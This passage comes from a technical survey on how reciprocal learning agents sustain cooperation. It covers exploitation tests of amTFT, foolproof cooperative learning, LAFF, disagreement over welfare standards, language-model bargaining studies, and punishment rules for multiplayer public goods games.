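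Both players earned more in the long run when the fixed player used amTFT, so even a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward would do better with amTFT than with a greedy agent.

The size of the incentives helps to explain the result. In Coins, agents earned 66 points more each when both cooperated than when both defected. Over 500 steps, the average game length in training, that is about 0.13 points a step. At the discount factor of 0.98 that Lerer and Peysakhovich used in training, the learner would lose about 6.6 points from permanent mutual defection and gain 1 from a theft, so a punishment of about nine steps is enough to outweigh the gain.

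The same test did not work in the Pong game. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that the learner would have to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, and that their training algorithm was unstable under those conditions. A rough calculation supports the first point. Two defectors in Pong each lose about 6 points more than two cooperators do. If a game lasts 1,000 steps, that is 0.006 points a step, so at the training discount factor of 0.99 even permanent punishment takes away only 0.6 points, less than the full point gained by scoring. The discount factor would have to be above about 0.994 for any punishment to deter, so a learner with the ordinary settings probably did not meet the theorem's condition.

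The learner's failure to find an exploit in Coins does not prove that none exists. The theorem covers a partner that knows the agent's policies and the state of its punishments. A learner that sees only the board, as the agents in self-play did, can't tell how close the running total is to the threshold, so it would struggle to steal while staying just below it.

Clifton and Riché's exploiter had this kind of knowledge, since it simulated the test that L-TFT uses to detect defection. In the equilibrium of the game between designers, the first designer used the most lenient test 88% of the time and the strictest 12% of the time. The second released an exploiter 12% of the time and a strict L-TFT agent otherwise. The exploiter earned slightly more than the strict L-TFT agent against the lenient test and much less against the strict one. Occasional strictness made exploitation rare but did not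 eliminate it over 4,000 steps.

In the most recent of these tests, Morri and colleagues trained a selfish PPO learner against their RQA agent. Without its switch, RQA was easy to exploit in the Traveler's Dilemma too, where it earned 4.9 a round to the learner's 8.5.

Morri and colleagues reported only the combined rewards of the agent with the switch and the learner it played, which is enough to rule out regular exploitation in one game but not in another. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. They earn only 4 in total when one player defects, so they must have cooperated almost all the time. In the Traveler's Dilemma, if one player names 10 and the other names 9, they earn 7 and 11, a total of 18 out of 20. The learner could therefore have regularly undercut the agent and still produced the totals of 16.8 and 19.3 that Morri and colleagues found.

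### Foolproof cooperative learning

Both theorems concern an agent that knows the game before it meets its partner. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) sought a guarantee for agents that start with no knowledge of the game. Their algorithm, FCL, is meant for Markov games that the same players play repeatedly.

Each FCL agent learns three kinds of Q-function while it plays. One gives the total reward of all the players when they cooperate. The others estimate, for each other player, how much it could gain by defecting on cooperators and how much it could still earn if everyone else tried to hurt it. The agents cooperate until a player defects, then punish that player for

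K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r)

games, rounded up. Here V_d is the player's payoff from defecting, V_c its payoff from cooperating and V_r its payoff while the others retaliate.

The agents also take turns. In one of Jacq and colleagues' matrix games, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, but a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets −3. The pair does best by alternating between these two roles, which gives each player an average of 3.5. FCL achieves this by learning the joint policy with the highest total payoff and then rotating the players' roles from one game to the next. In a symmetric game, this also maximizes the worst-off player's payoff.

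Jacq and colleagues proved that FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, meaning that after some finite time, no single player can raise its average reward by switching to another learning algorithm while the rest use FCL. The hard part of the proof is exploration, because an agent must sometimes act at random to learn the game. If the deviating player lets the others explore everything, their Q-functions converge, and their retaliation works as long as exploration is rare enough. If it keeps play within one part of the game, the others learn to cooperate and retaliate within that part, where the deviating player can't do better than by cooperating in the whole game.

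The formula for K guarantees only that defection is not better than cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2 and a lone defector gets 0, K is 1. A player that defects once and then suffers one retaliation averages (0 − 2)/2 = −1, the same as a cooperator. This tie probably explains why Jacq and colleagues found that one extra retaliation, which lowers the defector's average to −1.33, made FCL significantly more robust to selfish learners.

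Jacq and colleagues tested FCL on four matrix games and four small grid games, and selfish learners never earned more against it than another FCL agent did. The selfish learners used standard Q-learning and policy gradient algorithms, and the tests did not include an exploiter with knowledge of FCL. Morri and colleagues write that FCL mostly prevents exploitation by a standard learner but induces cooperation only when several copies of it play in the same game.

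The theorem requires much more cooperation between designers than amTFT does. All the agents must see one another's actions and rewards, and FCL agents must tell one another when they are exploring, because a random move would otherwise look like a defection. The proof covers a single deviating player, not a group that defects together. It also assumes a symmetric game small enough for tabular learning, and gives no bound on how long the agents may take to reach the equilibrium.

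### Refusing to reward a bully

An agent that adapts to its partner can be exploited in a different way. Suppose that in the game of Chicken, each player gets 0.5 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. The best response to a bully, a partner that always goes straight, is to swerve and accept 0.25. An agent that learns best responses therefore gives the bully 1, the highest payoff in the game. If the players instead took turns going straight, each would average 0.625.

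DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, designed an algorithm called LAFF that adapts to many partners but does not reward bullies. It has four strategies:

- learn the best response to the partner;
- demand the split that is best for itself, and punish a partner that refuses;
- demand the egalitarian split, in which the player who gains less over its guaranteed payoff gains as much as possible, and punish a partner that refuses;
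- play it safe and secure its guaranteed payoff.

LAFF starts with the strategy that has the highest potential reward, and moves down its list when a strategy earns clearly less than its target. To guard against bullies, LAFF switches to enforcing the egalitarian split if the best response earns less than a fair value the designer has set.

Resisting a bully can lower an agent's own payoff. In Chicken, LAFF's enforcement is to go straight half the time. Against a partner that always goes straight, LAFF then averages 0.125, half of what it would get by giving way. The bully averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it could get by taking turns, so a designer who expects to meet LAFF has no reason to release a bully.

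DiGiovanni and Tewari define non-exploitability against partners that base their moves on a limited number of recent rounds and leave the agent with less than the fair value, even when it responds as well as possible. An algorithm is non-exploitable if no such partner can beat its own egalitarian share by any fixed margin in the long run. They proved that LAFF has this property with high probability, provided that the game has an egalitarian split that punishment can enforce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, LAFF needs to remember at least two rounds to enforce this split, because its rule requires the loss from punishment to be strictly greater than the gain from defection.

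They also bounded LAFF's regret, which is the gap between the reward it earned and the benchmark for the kind of partner it faced. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the total gap grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so the bound on the average gap per round roughly halves each time the game becomes eight times as long.

If its partner learns to accept any demand, LAFF settles on the split that favours itself, so a split that is fair to both depends on the partner being willing to refuse. LAFF's guarantee is also narrower than amTFT's in some respects. It applies to two-player matrix games whose rewards both players know, and its definition of a bully excludes partners that exploit LAFF by learning as they play. DiGiovanni and Tewari chose this definition because they could not say what the best response to such a partner would be.

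### Why no guarantee covers every partner

A partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma might be a grim trigger player or an unconditional cooperator. The best response is to cooperate with the first and defect against the second. An agent can tell them apart only by defecting, and a single defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good. DiGiovanni and Tewari use this example to explain why they limited their guarantees to certain classes.

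Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved more generally that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated matrix game, even if each partner is sure to cooperate with an agent that plays some fixed strategy. They propose making assumptions about the partner, such as that it adapts rationally to the agent's behaviour, instead of searching for a universal method.

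The guarantees also depend on the benchmark. External regret, the usual measure in learning theory, compares an agent's reward with what the best fixed action would have earned if the partner had played the same moves. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout each earn 3 a round, but constant defection against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5, so after 1,000 rounds each has a regret of 2,000. An agent that minimises external regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore learns to defect.

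Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, introduced a measure of regret that compares the agent's reward with what another strategy would have earned if the partner had responded to it. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 once and then 1 a round, so it is no longer an attractive alternative. The best strategy is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2 points more in total than cooperating throughout. Tit-for-tat playing against itself therefore has a regret of 2 after any number of rounds.

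When all the players minimise this regret, they can learn certain subgame perfect equilibria of the repeated game, and in Liu and colleagues' Stag Hunt experiments this led to more cooperative outcomes. But if the partner can react to history in any way, regret in the worst case grows in proportion to the length of the game. Liu and colleagues therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories. Grim trigger breaks this condition because it makes opposite moves after two histories that differ only by one defection a thousand rounds ago.

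## When conditional cooperators disagree about what cooperation is

A reciprocal agent can also punish a partner that is not trying to cheat. Suppose two companies each build an agent that rewards cooperation and punishes defection, and each company decides for itself how to divide the gains from cooperating. If they choose different divisions, each agent may treat the other's attempt at a fair division as defection and punish it.

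### Why most experiments avoid the problem

An amTFT agent compares its partner's behaviour with a single cooperative policy that it learned in self-play. This comparison is safe if cooperative policies are interchangeable and all divide the total reward in the same way, as Lerer and Peysakhovich assume. Coins nearly meets both conditions, because the obvious way to cooperate is for each player to take only coins of its own colour, which gives the players equal shares.

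In a game that breaks these assumptions, the players must decide how to cooperate as well as whether to. Peysakhovich and Lerer left the question of how to cooperate out of their work on CCC and suggested that communication might solve it. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that the designer has to choose a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for the players to expect each other to settle on it. They chose the outcome with the highest total reward, but noted that people also follow social norms that vary with the context. A designer who prefers another focal point only has to change the reward that amTFT uses in cooperative training. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered having an agent find the focal point by itself far beyond the scope of their paper.

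### One game with three fair outcomes

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version, in which each player gets 0 if they choose different concerts:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Worst-off player | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
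| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow one fair coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The last three columns each show a different welfare function. The sum of payoffs (utilitarian welfare) is highest for Bach, the payoff of the worst-off player (egalitarian welfare) is highest for Stravinsky, and the product of payoffs (Nash welfare) is highest for the coin toss. If the coin lands on Bach with probability *p*, the product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is highest for a fair coin (*p* = 1/2).

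All three rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names does not change the score, and none picks an outcome that both players could improve on. These requirements rule out some demands. No impartial welfare function would favour payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10), so a player who insisted on (1, 11) would be uncooperative. In a symmetric game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule accepts a fair coin toss. Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" for the remaining cases, in which agents meet after being trained separately on different but reasonable welfare functions.

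The units of reward also matter. If player 2's designer doubles all of its agent's rewards, the agent's preferences do not change, but the payoffs from the two concerts become (4, 2) and (2, 4). The two sums are now equal, and the worst-off rule switches from Stravinsky to the coin toss. The coin toss still has the highest product, because doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product. However, maximising the product can leave a player worse off after the available payoffs improve.

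### Tit-for-tat has a standard of its own

A designer may build a welfare function into an agent without deliberately choosing one. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) analyses a donation game in which the two players have different costs and benefits. Tit-for-tat enforces equal payoffs when the players have the same costs and benefits, but when these differ, equal payoffs and proportional sharing are no longer the same.

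For example, suppose that player 1 can pay 1 point to give player 2 4 points, while player 2 can pay 1 point to give player 1 only 2. If player 2 always helps, the outcome depends on how often player 1 helps in return:

| What player 1 matches | How often player 1 helps | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The partner's moves | Always | 1 | 3 |
| The partner's payoff | 60% of rounds | 1.4 | 1.4 |
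| The benefit it receives | 50% of rounds | 1.5 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies moves, so it produces the arrangement in the first row. The Reciprocator balances each player's influence on the other's reward, which suggests the arrangement in the third row. A player that expects the first arrangement would see its partner defect in half of all rounds if the partner followed the third.

### What happens in cross-play

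Stastny and colleagues generalised amTFT so that the cooperative policy can be trained on any welfare function. They used the sum of rewards and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent earnings. They trained agents with this method and with LOLA, and tested each in self-play and cross-play.

Two of their games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two, a repeated version of the concert game above and an asymmetric version of Coins, are bargaining problems, in which the players prefer different cooperative outcomes. In asymmetric Coins, two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the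 highest total payoff, while the inequity-averse function lets the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

To make scores comparable across games, they scored each pair of agents under every welfare function in use, as a share of the best possible result, and kept the highest score. A pair could therefore score 1 by doing as well as possible under any one of them. Agents did well in cross-play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they did not.

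In the asymmetric Coins game, two amTFT agents from separate runs scored 0.82 when both used the sum of rewards as their standard of cooperation and 0.95 when both used the inequity-averse function. When the first agent used the sum and the second used the inequity-averse function, they scored 0.12. With the standards swapped, they scored 0.92. The mismatched pairs probably scored so differently because each agent in the first pair held the standard that favoured itself, while each agent in the second held the standard that favoured its partner and so claimed no more than its partner would allow.

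LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but they ran into the same problem. In the concert game, some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from runs that settled on different concerts failed to coordinate. If half the runs settle on each concert, half of random pairings earn nothing. In the asymmetric Coins game, LOLA mostly learned egalitarian policies, so agents from different runs had little to disagree about.

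Even when designers agree on a standard of cooperation, their agents may not learn it. In the concert game, some amTFT runs that used the sum of rewards learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs.

### How an agent comes to punish a cooperator

Suppose, for illustration, that in the asymmetric Coins game a Cooperation coin gives the red player 3 points and the blue player 1, and that blue's Disagreement coin gives blue 2. Red's cooperative policy maximises the players' total reward, while blue's also limits inequality. After two Cooperation coins, red has 6 points and blue has 2, so blue takes a Disagreement coin to narrow the gap. Red expected blue to collect another Cooperation coin for 1 point, so it records blue's extra point as a debit of 1. If the debit exceeds red's threshold, red punishes blue by refusing to collect coins, and both lose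 reward.

Forgiveness helps with accidents but doesn't solve this problem. When red resumes cooperating, the Cooperation coins widen the gap again, blue takes another Disagreement coin, and red punishes again. A higher threshold would make the punishments rarer but wouldn't end them.

The concert game has the opposite problem, because amTFT does not respond at all. If player 1 goes to Bach and player 2 to Stravinsky, player 2 gets 0 where player 1's standard would have given it 1. Player 1 records a debit of −1, which looks like generosity by player 2. Player 2 records a debit of −2 for player 1. Both keep going to their own concert forever and earn nothing. Stastny and colleagues think amTFT is right not to treat this as defection, but the agent has no other way to respond.

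CCC could also make this mistake. An agent that learned to expect 4 points a round from Bach would treat a steady 2 points from Stravinsky as evidence of defection.

### Agents that hold several standards

The remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose is to give an amTFT agent a set of welfare functions:

1. The agent starts with one function from its set, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If its partner seems to be cooperating by a different standard, the agent draws a new function from the set and follows that one.
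3. If the partner's behaviour is a defection and not just a different standard, the agent punishes it as usual.

The agent rules out a disagreement before it punishes. In the concert game, if one agent holds both standards and the other holds only one, the first needs two draws on average to find the other's standard. In the experiments, coordination in this game failed only when the agents had no standard in common.

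The pair that had scored 0.12 in the asymmetric Coins game improved to 0.69 when the second agent held both functions, and to 0.91 when the first did. The improvement depends on the designers listing the right functions in advance, and the rule for switching between them is also hand-built. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could discuss which principles to use.

A flexible agent ends up on its partner's terms if the partner is firm. The concert game shows what this means for the designers, if each firm agent insists on the standard that favours it:

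| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 accepts either |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 on average |

Each designer does best to release a flexible agent if the other's is firm, and a firm agent if the other's is flexible. The designers are therefore playing Chicken, and the disagreement has moved from the agents to them. If each releases a firm agent at random a third of the time, neither can do better by changing that rate alone. One pairing in nine is then between two firm agents and fails completely, and the players average 2.67 and 1.33, less than two flexible agents would earn.

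Stastny and colleagues write that adding functions to an agent's set leaves neither player worse off. This holds against a firm partner but not in the right-hand column, where player 1's average drops from 4 to 3 when it changes from firm to flexible.

### The case for firmness and the case for flexibility

The argument for firmness is that giving way rewards others for insisting. Suppose that player 1's agent wants Bach but gives way whenever its partner insists on Stravinsky. Player 2 then earns 2 by insisting and 1 by going along with Bach, so its designer will release an agent that insists. Stastny and colleagues make this argument more generally. If player 1's agent lets an insistent partner earn more than the partner would under player 1's own standard, that standard no longer gives an equilibrium, and in this sense the agent is exploitable.

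They also derive a limit on what two agents with different standards can each earn when they play each other. In the concert game, the limit is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. They state the limit for every mismatch, but their equilibrium argument supports it only when each agent holds the standard that favours itself.

The same concern arises between a buyer and a seller when neither knows how much the other values the goods. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that each side must weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, so some deals will fail even though both sides would have gained. These failures come from the players' incentives, so more capable agents may not avoid them.

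The argument for flexibility is that inflexible agents do badly against one another. Stastny and colleagues show that if both agents permanently punish the first departure from their own standard of cooperation, each eventually earns no more than its minimax payoff.

The tournament that Lee and colleagues ran in 2026 shows how much agents can lose this way in Chicken, where each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. M-FOS and SHAPER usually went straight, and DUOS did not give way to them, so they mostly crashed. M-FOS came last, while a naive learner came second. The Reciprocator won, but it earned about half of what players earn when both swerve. DUOS averaged 1.52 with SHAPER in the tournament and 1.81 without it. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had mainly learned to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners. Their refusal to yield did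 not come from principles of fairness, but the losses when neither side yields are the same.

An agent can also give way part of the time. If player 1 switches to Stravinsky in a share *g* of the rounds in which its partner insists on it, each player averages 2*g*. Player 2 could earn 1 by accepting Bach, so it gains nothing by insisting as long as *g* is at most 1/2. At *g* = 1/2 each player averages 1, whereas both would get nothing if player 1 never gave way. Generous tit-for-tat follows the same logic when it forgives as often as it can without making defection worthwhile. If both agents give way half the time and choose independently, they average 1.5 and 0.75, half of what a shared coin toss would give them.

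### Language models

Language models from different companies meet without any agreement on terms. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including games between models from different companies. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but it did not predict how much a model demanded in bargaining. Cooperative and uncooperative models alike demanded an average of 32% to 51% of the total. In the Nash demand game, where both players get nothing if their claims add up to more than the total, Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41%. Two players who each claim 41% leave 18% unclaimed, so these models are more likely to waste part of the total than to exceed it.

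Such modest demands make an agent easy to exploit. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that language models trading chips tended to offer more than they asked for, and other language models readily accepted, while people tended to offer one chip for each chip they requested. A more extractive partner could take advantage of the models' concessions, according to the study.

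Copies of one model don't always agree either. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), copies of several models played the repeated Battle of the Sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky. By the final rounds, Claude 3.5 was close to perfect coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that newer agents often chose different conventions and that each justified its own choice as the only natural one, which gives an agent little reason to suspect that its partner has chosen differently.

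Some evidence points the other way. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-oss-120B divided items with a partner without communicating, and both players did well because they rarely claimed the same item. In the negotiations in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of different models often did better than two copies of one model when their goals conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8% of the best joint result, compared with 68.2% and 63.7% when each was paired with a copy of itself. The advantage shrank as the players' goals became more compatible. The negotiating models could talk during the game, and nobody had trained them to enforce different standards, so they had more room to adjust than two amTFT agents.

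Piche and colleagues trained language models to reciprocate, but they only paired learned agents from the same training seed, so their results do not show whether agents from different runs would cooperate. Their game Trust-and-Split also hides any disagreement about fairness. Each player values the coins more about half the time, so giving all the coins to whoever values them more leads to equal shares over many rounds, just as splitting them equally does. If the same player always valued them more, the first rule would give that player 100 points a round and its partner nothing, while splitting the coins equally would give them 50 and 5.

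## Reciprocity among more than two agents

An agent with one partner can punish that partner by ceasing to cooperate. In a larger group, the same response also hurts members who have done nothing wrong. Most of the agents described so far, including amTFT, CCC and RQA, have faced only one partner at a time. Eccles and colleagues' imitators played in groups of five, but the four imitators in each group all followed a single innovator.

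### The targeting problem

Suppose that in each round five players decide whether to contribute 1 point to a common fund. The game triples the fund and shares it equally, so each contribution brings every player 0.6 points, including the player who made it. A player who keeps its point saves 1 and gives up 0.6, so it gains 0.4 whatever the others do. These are the earnings in one round:

| | Defector | Player who replies | Each of the other three |
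| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone contributes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One player defects | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| A second player withholds in reply | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Everyone withholds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reply lowers the defector's payoff by 0.6 points, which is more than it gained by defecting. But the three innocent players also lose 0.6 each, or 1.8 in total. These three now see two players not contributing, and unless they remember who stopped first, the punisher looks like a second defector. If they withhold in turn, cooperation ends. An agent that watches only its own reward, as CCC does, cannot tell whom to blame, because its reward falls by 0.6 whoever withholds.

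If the fund still only triples, each contribution is worth less to each member of a larger group, so it takes more players to deter one defector:

| Players | Gain from defecting | Defector's loss from each player who withholds | Players who must withhold | Innocent players who also lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 19 |
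| 100 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 33 | 66 |

In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran experiments in which people playing repeated dilemmas cooperated less in larger groups. This happened even though they kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a lone defector or cooperator constant, so that cooperation required the same patience in every group.

### Why reciprocity spreads less easily in groups

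In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled reciprocity in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Henrich and Boyd (2001), summarising the result in *Why People Punish Defectors*, write that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about 10 unless the members are very closely related. In groups of 100 or 1,000, reciprocity and kinship alone have almost no chance of producing cooperation.

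Part of the reason is that reciprocators rarely meet enough other reciprocators. Suppose that one player in ten is a reciprocator, the rest always defect, and groups form at random. In a pair, a reciprocator has a 10% chance of meeting another. In a group of five, the chance that all four others are reciprocators is 0.01%. A reciprocator that requires only two cooperators among the other four finds them about 5% of the time, but then two defectors can free-ride on three cooperators indefinitely. In the game above, the defectors would earn 1.8 points a round and the cooperators 0.8.

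Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, later argued that earlier models, including Boyd's own, were too pessimistic. Those models treated relatedness as a fixed chance that applies to each pair. In real populations, if two members of a group share a gene, the others are more likely to share it too, so cooperators cluster. Modest relatedness is then enough for a strategy to spread if it requires only a small fraction of the group to cooperate. Strategies that require nearly universal cooperation still need high relatedness.

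Eccles and colleagues chose to train groups in which four of the five agents were imitators, so their results do not show whether reciprocity could spread from a small minority.

### Conditioning on how many others cooperate

The simplest n-player version of tit-for-tat cooperates if enough of the other players did so in the previous round. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) defines a family of these strategies, which cooperate if at least *k* others did. A strategy with *k* = 0 always cooperates, and one with *k* equal to the group size always defects, because there are only *k* − 1 other players. The strictest conditional strategy, which requires all the others to cooperate, is neutrally stable when nobody makes mistakes, meaning that no rare alternative does better.

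In the five-player game, this strict rule deters defection easily. A player who defects against four such partners earns 2.4 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperating earns at least as much if the chance of another round is at least one sixth. But a single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation. In the next round, the other four defect in response while the offender cooperates. After that, no player sees four others cooperate, so everyone keeps defecting. Two tit-for-tat players would still take turns cooperating after such an accident.

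The table compares five rules, assuming that all five players use the same rule, or that four do and the fifth always defects. Full cooperation yields a payoff of 2 a round.

| Rule | After one accidental defection | Constant defector's long-run average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate if all four others did | Everyone defects for good | 0 |
| Cooperate if at least three others did | Cooperation continues | 2.4 |
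| Contribute the average of what the others gave | Contributions settle at 0.8 each | 0 |
| Cooperate if everyone made the same move (all-or-none) | Everyone defects once, then cooperates | 1.2 |
| CAPRI-5 | The other four defect once, then everyone cooperates | 0 |

The second rule tolerates one mistake, but also one permanent free rider. Matching the average makes the response to a mistake milder, but each mistake lowers the group's contributions a little further and nothing raises them again. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* found that graded reciprocity of this kind can take hold from a far wider range of starting populations than all-or-nothing reciprocity. However, it could realistically invade a population of defectors only when cooperation was almost as productive as it can be in a social dilemma. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies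 in multiplayer games* simulated strategies that included a proportional tit-for-tat and found that success depended heavily on group size.

All-or-none extends win-stay, lose-shift to groups and has the same weakness against a constant defector. In this game the defector averages 1.2, less than the 2 that a cooperator earns in a fully cooperative group. If the fund were multiplied by only 1.5, the defector would average 0.6, more than the cooperator's 0.5.

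*Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (Murase and Baek, 2018) looks for a strategy that restores cooperation after rare mistakes and never lets another player earn more than its user in the long run. It identifies an "observer" effect that makes a simple extension of tit-for-tat fail. When one player defects by accident and the others retaliate, the retaliators see each other defecting and go on punishing one another, even though the offender tries to make amends.

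To avoid this, players have to remember more. Murase and Baek proved that a deterministic strategy with both properties must remember at least as many rounds as there are players. For three players, they checked all 1.1 trillion strategies that remember two rounds and found none with both properties. They then constructed 256 that have both and remember three rounds.

CAPRI-n, introduced by Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, works for any number of players. Each player counts how often everyone has defected since the last round of full cooperation, and follows five rules:

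1. **Cooperate** if everyone did so in the last round.
2. **Accept** punishment, by cooperating, if no other player has defected more often than you.
3. **Punish**, by defecting, if some player has defected more often than you.
4. **Recover**, by cooperating, if full cooperation is too long ago to remember but all players except one cooperated in the last round.
5. **In** all other cases, defect.

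The first three rules also require that no player's defections over the remembered rounds exceed another's by *n* or more. If Alice defects by accident in a group of three, play continues like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | D (mistake) | C | C |
| Bob | C | D | C |
| Charlie | C | D | C |

After round 2, each player has defected once. Bob does not punish Charlie for defecting in round 2 because their defection counts are equal. In the five-player game, each player loses 2 points from the same sequence, as much as a whole round of cooperation is worth.

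CAPRI-n needs a memory of 2*n* − 1 rounds, or nine for five players. Its guarantee of full cooperation holds only as the error rate approaches zero. If five players fall into mutual defection, four of them must cooperate by mistake in the same round to escape. With a 1% error rate, that happens about once in 20 million rounds. CAPRI-n also earns more than unconditional cooperators when it plays with them, which a designer may not want.

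All these rules assume that players can see exactly who cooperated. In Coins or Cleanup, an agent would have to estimate this for each member, and the chance of at least one error grows with the size of the group. If a detector wrongly flags a cooperator 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a rule that requires all four others in a group of five to cooperate punishes a fully cooperative group 19% of the time. In a group of twenty, the equivalent rule does so 62% of the time. Tolerating one flag in the group of five reduces the rate from 19% to 1.4%.

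### Punishing one agent, and who pays for it

A fine or a zap hurts only its target. Suppose that in the five-player game a fine takes 0.6 points from a defector and 0.2 from the player who imposes it. The defector loses as much as it would if someone withheld a contribution, and the three bystanders lose nothing. But the punisher gains 0.4 points by withholding and loses 0.2 by fining, so each player would prefer someone else to impose the fine.

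Henrich and Boyd use the term "second-order free riders" for players who cooperate but never punish. These players earn slightly more than punishers, so punishment tends to disappear, and then cooperation does too. Punishing the non-punishers creates the same problem one level up, because it also lowers the punisher's payoff.

Henrich and Boyd answer that the advantage of not punishing becomes very small once defection is rare. In the example, if players defect by accident 1% of the time and each player fines every defector, punishing lowers a player's payoff by about 0.008 points a round. Cooperating when there is no punishment lowers it by 0.4. A weak tendency to copy common behaviour can outweigh the smaller loss. Henrich and Boyd measure this tendency on a scale from 0, where people copy only successful behaviour, to 1, where they copy only common behaviour. The level needed to sustain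 punishment is roughly the error rate times the ratio of the punisher's loss to the target's, or 0.003 here. Sustaining cooperation without punishment would need a level above 0.5.

This is a model of how customs spread among people. A reinforcement learning agent trained on its own reward has no tendency to copy others unless the designer adds one, as Eccles and colleagues did for their imitators.

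Experiments with people support the importance of targeting individual defectors. According to Richerson, Boyd and Henrich's *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2002), defections in repeated commons games lead to further defections until contributions are close to zero, whereas contributions stabilise if players can punish defectors. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) found a way to target low contributors without fines. They arranged groups averaging 39 people in a ring, and after each round of a public goods game, each person played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their two neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little, and low contributors gave more if both neighbours defected on them. Refusing to help one neighbour doesn't harm bystanders and saves the punisher the cost of helping, so punishment doesn't depend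 on volunteers willing to pay for it.

The size of the punishment can also depend on the offender's record. Graduated sanctions, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in many long-lasting commons, start small and rise with repeated offences. If fines in the five-player game start at 0.1 and double each time, a player who gains 0.4 from each defection starts to lose on the fourth, when the fine is 0.8, while a cooperator whom the others accuse once by mistake loses only 0.1. Each agent has to keep a separate record for every other member. Old offences must eventually expire or false alarms will build up, as with an amTFT agent that raises α after each punishment.

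*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, May 2026) is a collection of twenty environments built around games with continuous levels of cooperation. Its environments for three or more actors include GraduatedSanction-v0. The collection's model of reciprocity limits each response with the function tanh(κ*x*), where *x* measures the partner's recent conduct and κ sets the sensitivity. With κ at 1, the response is 0.1 when *x* is 0.1, 0.46 when *x* is 0.5 and 0.96 when *x* is 2. Small offences therefore get a proportionate response, and retaliation for large ones is limited. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on every environment, with seven random seeds each. These were general-purpose learning methods, so the results do not compare reciprocal agents such as amTFT or the imitators.

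### When help can only flow in a circle

In some groups, an agent cannot return a favour to the agent that did it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) defines a circular dilemma as a game in which each player can help the next one in a ring but not the previous one, and the giver loses something by helping but the receiver can gain more.

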